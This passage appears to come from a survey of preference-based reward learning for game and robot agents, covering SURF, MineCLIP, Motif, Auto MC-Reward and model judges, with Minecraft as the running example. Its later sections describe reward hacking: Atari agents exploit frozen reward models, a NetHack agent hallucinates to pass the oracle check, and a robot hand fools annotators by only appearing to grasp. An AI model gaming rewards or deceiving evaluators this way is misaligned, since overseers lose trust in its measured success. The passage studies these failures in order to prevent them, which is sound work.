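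*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two techniques to PEBBLE that create more training data without asking people more questions. The first uses pairs of clips that nobody has labelled. If the reward model gives one clip more than a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, the program records that prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if it were a person's answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 99 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 between the two clips' total rewards. Some tasks used a threshold of 99.9 per cent.

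Pseudo-labels strengthen distinctions the reward model has already learned and add no new information about what people want. At the 99 per cent threshold, a pseudo-label pushes the totals apart with a strength of at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a human answer that the model could not predict. But unlabelled pairs need no human judgments, and the researchers drew four of them for every labelled pair in each round of training. A threshold of 95 per cent led to worse results.

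The other technique is to cut a shorter stretch at random from each clip in a labelled pair and keep the original answer. Both stretches must be the same length, because the formula compares sums. One label can then produce many slightly different training examples, assuming the person would still prefer the stretch from the same clip.

With SURF, a simulated robot arm learned to open a window from 400 synthetic labels as well as one trained on the true score, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500 labels. On a walking task, the gains were largest with only 50 or 100 labels. A robot also learned to walk from images with 200 labels. That result is the closest to Minecraft, although a small picture of one robot is much simpler than a Minecraft landscape.

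Cutting clips could produce misleading labels in the waterfall task. If an annotator preferred a clip because water began to fall in its last ten steps, a shorter stretch might leave the water out and attach the label to a walk uphill. In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues tried a different method of learning from unlabelled observations, but it saved few labels and made training less stable.

### Learning how the world responds

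A network can also learn from unlabelled experience what usually happens after an action. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains part of the reward model on consecutive steps, so that its internal representation of a state and action helps predict what follows. The reward model then learns people's preferences from this representation. If two postures lead to similar movements, the network can represent them similarly, so a label about one also affects the reward it predicts for the other.

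With 50 labels, this method performed 83 per cent as well as training on the true reward for a four-legged robot, and 66 per cent as well for a two-legged one. Without the extra training, the figures were 38 and 21 per cent. The idea could suit Minecraft, where unlabelled recordings are plentiful and tipping a bucket has a predictable effect, but these results are for simulated robots.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, use predictions to create the clips themselves. Their agent plans in this order:

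1. It samples many sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead.
2. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward.
3. It samples new sequences similar to those and repeats the process.

Clips from early rounds are close to random, while later ones show behaviour that the current reward model scores highly. Pairing clips from different rounds gives annotators varied choices without extra computation. The program then uses the calculation described above to select the pairs expected to provide the most information. Like ReQueST, the method can expose a mistake in the reward before the agent acts on it, but annotators only choose between two imagined clips instead of judging every imagined situation.

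The researchers also generate labels from demonstrations. They clone the demonstrator's behaviour, run the clone in the learned world with different amounts of random action, and rank the less random versions higher. In Minecraft, these labels might have the same weakness as the automatic labels from the BASALT team NotYourRL.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence that their agents need fewer steps in the real environment, which is different from needing fewer labels. Reducing steps matters more for a physical robot than for Minecraft, where researchers can run many copies of the game.

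### Starting from a rough reward

People often know something about a task before any comparisons begin. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, put this knowledge into a fixed reward r₀ and use preferences to learn a correction r′:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The researchers train the correction r′ by applying the usual loss to the combined reward. They normalise r₀ and limit r′ to between −1 and 1 so that the two have similar sizes. If the task is to build a waterfall, r₀ might give a point when falling water is in view. People's answers would then be needed only for what this rule misses, such as whether the agent made the waterfall and whether it is beautiful. Correcting a flawed programmed reward is also a way to deal with reward hacking.

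Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of starting reward on simulated robots: a simple formula, such as the distance from the robot's hand to an object; code written by the language model GPT-5; and a reward learned from demonstrations. In their standard robot-arm experiments, a synthetic annotator gave 50 answers every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 answers. When the researchers cut the 50 answers to five, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, while agents that started with the formula or the generated code still succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

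Agents trained only on the starting reward, r₀, succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time in tasks where those trained on the combined reward succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The combined reward still led to 100 per cent success when the researchers reversed the sign of r₀. The correction receives r₀ as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. Accurate preferences can therefore overcome a badly wrong starting reward, at least in a simple robot task.

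### Annotators who make mistakes

Most of these experiments use a synthetic annotator that never makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to test what happens when annotators are less reliable.

| Synthetic annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Prefers the clip with the higher total score |
| Noisy | Chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close comparisons often go the wrong way |
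| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if both clips score too low |
| Tie-giving | Answers "equal" if the scores are close |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted annotator puts about two-thirds of the weight on the last ten steps. This imitates a person who remembers the end of a video best.

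PEBBLE still beat the 2017-style method in most tasks, but both often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken annotators. On the four-legged robot, the annotators that skipped pairs or declared ties led to better results than the perfect one, which always had to name a winner. This is a good reason to let people skip a pair or call it equal. Lee and colleagues also tested softened labels, which treat a definite answer as 95 per cent certain, but these barely helped against mistakes. Asking more questions early in training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, was not much better than asking at a steady rate.

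Cao and colleagues tested wrong answers on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The table shows the success rates.

| Reward | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With a simple formula | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With code from a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With a reward from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

An error rate of 10 per cent is realistic, since it is within the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed. Errors at that rate did little damage in most Atari games but severely hurt the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors can also be systematic. The Pong annotators who valued hitting the ball over scoring did so consistently, so more answers from them would not have corrected the reward.

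### Tests with people and in games

Cao and colleagues also asked five volunteers to train a robot arm to open a window by answering 400 questions, 20 in each round. Agents with a simple starting reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE agents. But the volunteers had to avoid ties, and they saw each clip's cumulative reward above the video as a rough guide. No such number would be available for judging the beauty of a waterfall. The researchers also ran their agents on a physical robot, but they had trained those agents in simulation with synthetic labels.

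SURF's savings, PEBBLE's advantage over the 2017 method, and nearly all the gains from residual rewards were measured only on simulated robots with synthetic annotators. None of these three studies includes an open-ended game, so their label counts are a poor guide to what a Minecraft task would need. The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues are closer to such a task, and neither uncertainty-based selection nor learning from unlabelled observations helped much in them.

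More recently, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) applied some of the same techniques to groups of agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. Their method recalculates stored rewards, as PEBBLE does, and learns a separate reward model for each agent. It performed about as well as training on programmed rewards in benchmark tasks and on a simulated phone production line. The preferences came from hand-written rules, which labeled 300 pairs per agent in each round. At four seconds a pair, a person would need 20 minutes per agent for every round.

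Robot control is also an easier setting for learning from few labels. Lee and colleagues chose B-Pref tasks in which the agent receives joint positions and the score changes at nearly every step. They left out images and rare rewards because these add the difficulties of learning to see and explore. A Minecraft agent building a waterfall faces both difficulties, since it learns from pixels and pours the water in only a few of its 1,700 steps.

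## Using pretrained models as judges

Choosing questions carefully reduces the number of answers needed, but people still have to provide them. A model pretrained on internet text or video can answer far more questions than a person, and it has already learned a good deal about how people play games. Researchers have used such models in place of human annotators in three ways: to score how well a video matches an instruction, to compare two observations, and to write the code of a reward function. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), divides this work in the same way.

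### Matching video to an instruction

Many Minecraft players narrate the gameplay videos they post. For *MineDojo* (2022), Fan, Wang and colleagues collected more than 730,000 of these videos, totaling 33 years of footage. They extracted 640,000 short snippets with the words spoken at the time, and trained a network called MineCLIP to match the words to the snippets.

MineCLIP is a vision-language model, meaning a model that takes images or video together with text. It converts the last 16 frames on the agent's screen into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and measures how well the two lists agree. To produce a reward, a program compares the video with the agent's instruction and with sentences about other tasks. If the instruction is "shear a sheep", the others might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The reward is

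r = max(P − 1/N, 0),

where P is the probability MineCLIP gives to the instruction and N is the number of sentences. With four sentences, a probability of 0.7 earns 0.45 points. A probability below 0.25, which is what guessing would give, earns nothing. This correction turned out to be essential. When the researchers used P alone as the reward, the success rate for hunting a cow fell from 83.5 per cent to zero.

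The formula suits tasks that involve moving animals. But if the task was to find a portal, the agent could earn reward by staring at one from a distance, because the picture already matched the instruction. For tasks like this, the researchers rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next, Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, so that staring earned nothing further. The Playhouse team rewarded changes in utility in much the same way. Agents trained with this version on the animal tasks mostly failed.

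*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) has another solution, which is to reward the agent only when its MineCLIP score, averaged over 50 steps, reaches a new maximum for the episode. The reward is that average minus 21, multiplied by 0.005. An average of 25 therefore earns 0.02 points the first time and nothing more if the agent stays where it is. Obtaining the target item earns a full point.

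### How MineCLIP compares with hand-written rewards

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on 12 tasks, eight of which have a success condition that a program can check. They also wrote detailed rewards for these eight, using information from inside the simulator. For milking a cow, the hand-written reward gave 10 points for each unit of distance the agent got closer to the cow than it had been so far, and 200 points for getting the milk. The MineCLIP agents also received a reward for success. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

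| Task | MineCLIP plus success reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

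Agents did much better with MineCLIP than when rewarded for success alone. The hand-written rewards did better than MineCLIP on six of the eight tasks, with an average success rate of 45 per cent against 37 per cent. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, since with only eight tasks and large differences between training runs, the test could easily miss a real gap.

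The other four tasks were finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. They had no programmed success check, so MineCLIP provided the entire reward and was also used to judge whether the trained agents had succeeded. It classified 37, 33, 92 and 98 per cent of episodes as successful, respectively. To test its accuracy, people assembled 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of each task, and MineCLIP classified nearly all of them correctly. It can evidently recognise a clear success, but an agent trained to raise its score may learn behaviour that people would classify differently, so human ratings of the trained agents would have been better evidence.

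None of the 12 tasks depends on how well the agent does something. In the waterfall task, MineCLIP would give a high score to video that resembles footage in which players talk about waterfalls. Video of a natural waterfall would probably score highly too, so the agent might again walk up to one with its bucket still full. Adding "beautiful" to the instruction would help only if players reserve the word for better waterfalls.

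### Comparing messages in NetHack

A language model can also answer the annotator's usual question of which of two things is better. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried this in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. NetHack displays a short text message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers used these messages as descriptions of what was happening, in four steps:

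1. Agents play the game while a program records what appears on the screen.
2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, receives two of the messages. It writes down what it knows about NetHack, analyses the messages, and picks the better one or neither.
3. A small reward model trains on these answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, with "neither" treated as a tie.
4. A new agent trains on the output of the reward model.

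The large model is needed only in the second step, so it does not slow down the agent's millions of training steps. Each label compares two single messages, so the reward model does not have to divide a clip's total reward among its steps.

Llama 2 tended to favour messages that suggest progress, including the one about the door. An agent rewarded for every such message could open and close the same door forever. The researchers therefore set the reward to zero if the reward model's output r̂ was below a threshold, and otherwise to

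r = r̂ / N^β,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. If β is 1, a message worth 1 point earns 1 point the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.33 the third.

The resulting agent achieved a higher game score than one trained to maximise the score itself, and an agent trained on both rewards did better still. The score-trained agent rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. On tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level, agents trained only on the task's reward never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned quickly but ended up behind a method that rewards novelty.

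Motif still relied partly on the game's score. The recorded messages came from agents that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps and got far enough in the game to produce a wide range of messages. In a new game without a score, researchers would need another source of varied recordings, such as human play.

### What a change of wording can do

The standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Without these hints, the agent still played well but scored less. Compared with the prompt without hints, a prompt that favoured gold led to 106 per cent more gold, one that favoured combat led to 150 per cent more kills, and one that favoured going down the dungeon led to 17 per cent more descents.

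One sentence can therefore steer an agent, but its effects are hard to predict. In the clearest example, the agent earns 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with Motif's, and the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

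The agent, however, almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters appear on the screen as other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking. If the monster happened to look like the oracle, the program that checked for success gave the agent its 50 points.

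The loophole was in the programmed check, which relied on what the screen displayed. An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found it. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and it needed those skills to exploit the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unacceptable behaviour when combined.

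The researchers then reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same, and the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference in the score task. The researchers could not tell from the prompt alone which agent would cheat, so they had to watch it play. They also tested a version of the oracle task in which success counts only when the agent is not hallucinating. Motif still did well, although it succeeded less often.

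Larger versions of Llama 2 led to better agents on the task of reaching the third level. Language models have improved a lot since Llama 2, so Motif's results probably understate how well a current model could judge NetHack messages. But a better judge would not have fixed the faulty check for the oracle.

### Judging during training

Motif collects all of its language model's judgments before the new agent starts to learn. If the agent later does something the recordings don't cover, the reward model has to extrapolate. Two successors from 2024 collect judgments from a pretrained model while the agent is training, which is equivalent to online human feedback.

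*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) introduces ONI. In two versions of ONI, a language model labels one message at a time by whether it is extremely helpful for making progress in the game. One version looks up stored labels, and the other trains a classifier to predict them. Single labels are simple to reuse, but they contain less information than comparisons. If killing a weak monster and discovering a new level are both labeled helpful, the labels do not show which is better.

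*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) keeps the comparisons. Its language model reads two short descriptions of gameplay and chooses one or neither, with a separate prompt for judging during training. Both works still tell the model to prefer a high score, monster kills, gold and descending the stairs. Making the judgments during training keeps them relevant to the agent's current behaviour, but the researchers continue to define good play.

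### Rewards that a language model writes as code

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for Minecraft as Python programs. GPT-4 has three roles, each with its own prompt. The designer writes the reward function from a description of the task. The critic checks the code for errors and can return it to the designer up to three times. After an agent trains on the reward, the analyst reads the records of ten failed attempts and suggests improvements for the next version.

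The designer writes one function for major events, such as success or death, and another for signs of progress. Only the signs of their outputs count:

R = sign(major event) + 0.1 × sign(progress).

An agent might earn 0.1 points for moving closer to a tree and 1.1 for reaching it while making progress. Because the reward sizes are fixed, the language model doesn't have to balance dozens of numbers.

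The search for diamonds shows why revision is necessary. The first reward encouraged movement, so the agent walked back and forth in the same place. GPT-4 changed the code to reward visiting new locations. The agent then kept dying in lava, so the next version penalised it for having lava in view. The agent responded by looking up or down, which kept the lava out of view but made exploration impossible. A third revision limited how far it could tilt its view. After that, the agent learned to turn left or right and continue searching.

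The table compares success rates. All the reinforcement learning agents started from a policy that had learned by imitation.

| Training | Find diamond ore | Approach a tree | Approach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

MineCLIP was a strong alternative above ground but barely helped underground, where most scenes look alike. Li and colleagues also measured how much each of GPT-4's roles contributed. With the designer alone, agents found diamond ore 35.1 per cent of the time, which was worse than imitation. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5 per cent, and adding the analyst raised it to 45.2 per cent. GPT-4's first reward therefore hurt performance, and the benefit came from checking and revising it.

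In a longer task, the agent started at the beginning of the game and had to obtain all the tools it needed to get a diamond. Auto MC-Reward increased the success rate from 28.8 to 36.5 per cent in a forest and from zero to 28.1 per cent on a plain.

These tasks all have clear success conditions. The reward code reads the distance to each type of visible block, changes in the inventory, and the agent's health and past locations. None of these inputs indicates whether a waterfall is beautiful, so GPT-4 would have the same difficulty as a human programmer in writing a reward for beauty, and the analyst would have no reliable record of which attempts had failed.

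Eureka, a 2023 system by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, also uses a language model to write reward code, but for robot control. Li and colleagues point out that it requires the complete code or a description of the environment, which is not available for an open world. Their own system needs only a fixed list of measurements.

In-context preference learning (ICPL), proposed by Chao Yu and colleagues in 2024, brings human judgment back into this process. The language model writes several reward functions, agents train on them, and people choose between the resulting behaviours. The model receives these choices in its next prompt and writes better candidates. This suits the waterfall task better than a success check does. But agents must train on each new candidate before anyone can judge it, and the final reward can still depend only on what the code can measure.

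### When the judge approves failures

A judge that works from video can mistakenly reward failed attempts, which an agent then learns to repeat. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. A vision-language model was given the instruction and the video and asked whether the robot had succeeded. As the robot trained on the answers, its reward went up, but it never completed the task. The model gave false positives, often declaring success when the robot had only picked up the object.

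False positives do the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. In another task, where the robot moves a can, the same judge recognised every completed attempt but also approved 26.1 per cent of clips in which the task was unfinished. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 10 out of 1,000 attempts. At those error rates, the judge would approve all 10 successes and 258 of the failures, so 96 per cent of the rewards would go to failed attempts.

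Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations in which a person has marked the moment of success. A program cuts each recording off at every possible point, which produces many examples of unfinished attempts. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

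score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes approved.

The small weight on successes makes avoiding false positives the priority. As a result, an instruction that leads the judge to reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search reaches such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times for each task, with 100 steps per run, and used the best result.

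For the can task, three demonstrations reduced the false positive rate from 26.1 per cent to zero. The judge also approved fewer real successes, 68.8 per cent compared with 100 per cent before. In the example above, it would now approve about 7 of the 10 successes and none of the failures. The improved instructions describe what success looks like, for example that a mug must be fully under the coffee machine. Some of these instructions are factually wrong but still work. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceives it as red next to the robot's gripper.

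Better instructions raised robots' success rates by up to 40 percentage points in simulation. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success rate was 20 points higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of a robot trained with a hand-written success check. The zero false positive rate is less certain than these results, because the program measured it on the same demonstrations it had used to choose the instruction. All the failures in that set were also unfinished versions of good attempts, whereas a robot in training fails in many other ways.

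Another remedy is to require more confidence from the judge. In *VLAW* (2026), Guo, Lee and colleagues trained a robot to stack blocks, open books, scoop snacks, and erase and draw marks on a whiteboard. They used both real attempts and clips generated by a world model, and a vision-language model selected the successful clips for the robot to imitate. When this judge simply answered yes or no, it approved 23 of 40 clips that the researchers had labelled, and eight of those 23 showed failures.

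Guo and colleagues then accepted a clip only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, so a clip at 0.6, which would previously have passed, no longer did. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. After two rounds of training, the robot's average success rate had risen from 46.0 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for a robot that imitated only its successful real attempts. That gain reflects the whole method, so it does not show how much the threshold contributed. The researchers had also trained the judge on success labels from real attempts.

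Both remedies reduce false successes but make the judge miss some real ones. That tradeoff is sensible in Minecraft, where it is easy to try again. But in both studies the judge decided whether a robot had finished a task, and a judge that can tell whether there is a waterfall may still be poor at telling which of two waterfalls is better. The judges were also fairly small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes, though they would take longer to answer.

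### How recent game agents use model judges

SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, plays many commercial 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) reports in *SIMA 2* that the agent's main reinforcement learning relies on tasks that a program can check, for example by reading text on the screen to find out whether the player has collected an item. Human ratings have a supporting role. People watch recordings and say whether the player succeeded, or which of two players did better, and the team uses their answers to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models.

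SIMA 2 relies on model judges in worlds for which nobody has written checks. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the recordings. The agent then learns from the scored attempts. The team reports that SIMA 2 acquired new skills this way without further human input, including in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. This is the closest current example of a model replacing the annotator in an open-ended environment. The headline result, that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate, comes instead from games the agent had trained on, where success was measured by human ratings and programmed checks.

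SENSEI, a 2025 method for exploring without a set task, uses a vision-language model to compare images, so it doesn't need text messages like those in NetHack. Gumbsch and colleagues note that its rewards worked better when a model wrote the prompt from screenshots than when people wrote it. *Apprentice*, by contrast, uses hand-written programs to evaluate its agent. Programmed checks thus remain important in recent game agents despite capable model judges, which makes sense because false positives can do so much damage.

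### Whose preferences the judge represents

An annotator's labels reflect one person's opinion, and researchers can ask that person to explain them. A pretrained judge's preferences come from several groups of people, most of whom never saw the agent.

MineCLIP's training data came from Minecraft players who publish videos. *MineDojo* kept only videos that had an English transcript, had at least 100 views and lasted at least a minute, so players who build quietly or attract few viewers had no influence. The players who were included were talking as they played, not rating anything, so MineCLIP learned what they tend to say about a scene, not what they think is good.

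Llama 2 learned from text that people wrote, and then from people's preferences between chatbot answers. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why Motif's agents behave in ways that seem natural to people, such as killing their pets less often. But the people who rated chatbot answers were not judging NetHack. The researchers also had a large influence through the prompt, which could lead agents to collect gold or seek out fights. If researchers ask for a "beautiful" waterfall without defining the word, the model uses a meaning from its training that nobody on the project chose.

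A model's answers are also likely to be more uniform than a group of people's. If ten annotators were asked whether a waterfall is more beautiful with a cave behind it, they might split six to four, and the Bradley-Terry formula would turn that split into a small difference in reward. If a single model gave the same answer ten times, the reward model would learn a large difference, even though people are almost evenly divided.

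Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of the agent's own clips and comparing their answers with the model's. The clips have to be recent, because the agent's behaviour changes as it trains, and more than one person has to label each clip. The SIMA Team collects five ratings for each video because raters do not always agree on whether a player has completed a task. Raters would probably disagree more often when judging beauty.

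## When the agent exploits the learned reward

Labels from people or a pretrained judge cover only a small part of what an agent can do, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, and some of that behaviour scores highly only because the prediction is wrong. An agent that settles on such behaviour is reward hacking, meaning it raises its measured reward without serving the intended goal. The CoastRunners boat did this with a programmed score. An agent can do the same with a learned reward, but people can correct that reward while the agent trains.

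### Why training finds the errors

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead an agent. Suppose an agent can choose between 1,000 behaviours that people would consider equally good, and the reward model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward will then look about 3.2 points better than it is, because it is the one with the largest positive error.

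Errors also tend to be larger for unfamiliar behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. Their survey covers language and multimodal models, but the same can happen in Minecraft. If the only labelled clips with a lot of blue show good waterfalls, a reward model can fit the labels by rewarding blue. This error does no harm until an agent learns to earn reward by flooding hillsides or looking at a lake.

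In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found two further errors that comparisons allow. The first is in the size of rewards. Two clips worth 10 and 11 points produce the same label as two clips worth 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that include clips of intermediate value. The second is in the timing of rewards. The learned reward generally followed the game score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. If a reward model spreads the reward for picking up a key over several nearby frames, the long-run total is right for an agent that takes the key and moves on, but an agent that hovers beside the key can collect part of the reward repeatedly.

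### Frozen reward models in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the labels stop. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from their best run with 6,800 labels and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made learning easier.

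The agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes in the learned reward, and from then on the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

These reward models had already guided successful agents, but during the original run, new labels kept correcting the reward model on whatever the agent was doing at the time. The new agent learned along a different path and reached situations the labels did not cover, so a reward model that works for one agent can fail for the next.

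With online feedback, meaning labels collected on the agent's current behaviour, Ibarz and colleagues found that the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. These drops were temporary because once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, lost comparisons and stopped earning a high reward. This is good evidence that fresh labels can stop exploits in Atari. However, the annotator in these runs was a program that read the game score, so no exploit could cause it to mislabel a clip.

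Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure in 2017, when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. They attributed this to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. Early clips of an unskilled player probably contain many missed balls and few winning shots, so the agent mostly learns from the labels not to miss.

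### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Fresh labels help only if annotators can recognise the exploit. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead. From the camera's angle, this looked like a successful grasp.

The reward model may have predicted people's judgments well in this case, but those judgments were wrong, and more labels from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped annotators judge depth.

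### Finding the cause of a bad result

An agent can also do badly without exploiting the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes: the reward model doesn't fit the labels, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, annotators make mistakes, or annotators want something other than a high game score. The table shows the pattern each cause should produce in the training curves and a test for it.

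| Cause | Training curves | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | Predicted reward and score move independently | Plot learned reward against score for many stretches of play; the points do not form a line |
| Poor optimisation | Both stay low | Train an agent directly on the score; it also does badly |
| Mislabelling | Predicted reward rises while the score dips or lags | Give a synthetic annotator the same error rate; the score drops by a similar amount |
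| A different human goal | Predicted reward rises steadily while the score stays flat or falls | Compare reward models; the one trained on synthetic labels follows the score, but the one trained on human labels does not |

The reward model's loss can be a misleading guide to how well it fits the labels. An "equal" label has a loss of at least 0.69, so if 60 per cent of the labels are ties, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of about 0.42. Ibarz and colleagues therefore compared the loss with the lower limit set by the ties. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times this limit, yet the agent played well. The game's score depends on the car's speed, so the synthetic annotator picked winners between almost identical clips. The reward model missed those tiny differences but learned the important events, such as crashes.

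By contrast, the loss was close to the limit in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the three games in which agents exploited the frozen reward. A reward model with a low loss fits the labelled clips but may be inaccurate elsewhere.

Optimisation was part of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Even an agent trained on the game's own score reached only 14 per cent of the demonstrator's average, so a better reward model alone could not have closed most of the gap. The human annotators also penalised deaths, which the game does not, and this made the agent passive. In Pong and Breakout, where annotators cared most about hitting the ball, agents sometimes let it drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

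When the predicted reward rises while the game score falls, the agent may be exploiting an error in the reward model, or the annotators may want something other than a high score. Researchers can tell which by showing the annotators recent clips of the agent. If the annotators dislike the behavior, the agent is exploiting an error. If they approve, their preferences differ from the game's scoring, unless the agent has fooled them as the robot hand did.

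### Reward pits

Annotators can also trap an agent when they try to encourage it to explore. Ibarz and colleagues found that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but these labels created what the researchers call reward pits, in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

Suppose annotators of the waterfall task prefer clips of an agent walking uphill, because a good waterfall needs height. The reward model learns to give 0.1 points for each uphill step and none for each downhill step. An agent that repeatedly walks ten steps up and ten steps down earns 1 point per loop, or 300 points in a 6,000-step episode. If pouring the water is worth 5 points, the agent has little reason to stop looping and pour it.

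An experiment by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, helps explain why people give such feedback. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, and in the final episode every dog took the same detour, which avoided the forbidden squares but was not the shortest route.

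| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Average rating for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Walked straight through the forbidden squares | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People were rating the dog's improvement, so some praised the same step that others criticized. An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed reward keeps rewarding the step after it has stopped being an improvement. Some people also praise too freely. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with the game Tetris in which 17 per cent of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that played terribly.

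MacGlashan and colleagues propose treating feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent always takes an action worth 2 points, an alternative worth 5 has an advantage of 3. Once the agent always takes the better action, that action's advantage is zero and the trainer should stop praising it. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback to adjust the policy without a reward model. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. But a person has to give feedback while the agent learns, which Christiano and colleagues consider infeasible for Atari, where agents need thousands of hours of practice.

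Reward pits are an important exception to the good results with online feedback, since they occurred even though annotators were labelling current behaviour. The annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. More frequent labels might have helped, but not if annotators continued to prefer clips that looked like exploration. A reward model that takes only the last few frames as input also can't distinguish an agent's first climb from its tenth.

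### Fresh labels on current behaviour

More recent evidence on fresh labels comes from language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In each round, they used a large reward model in place of human annotators to label responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels.

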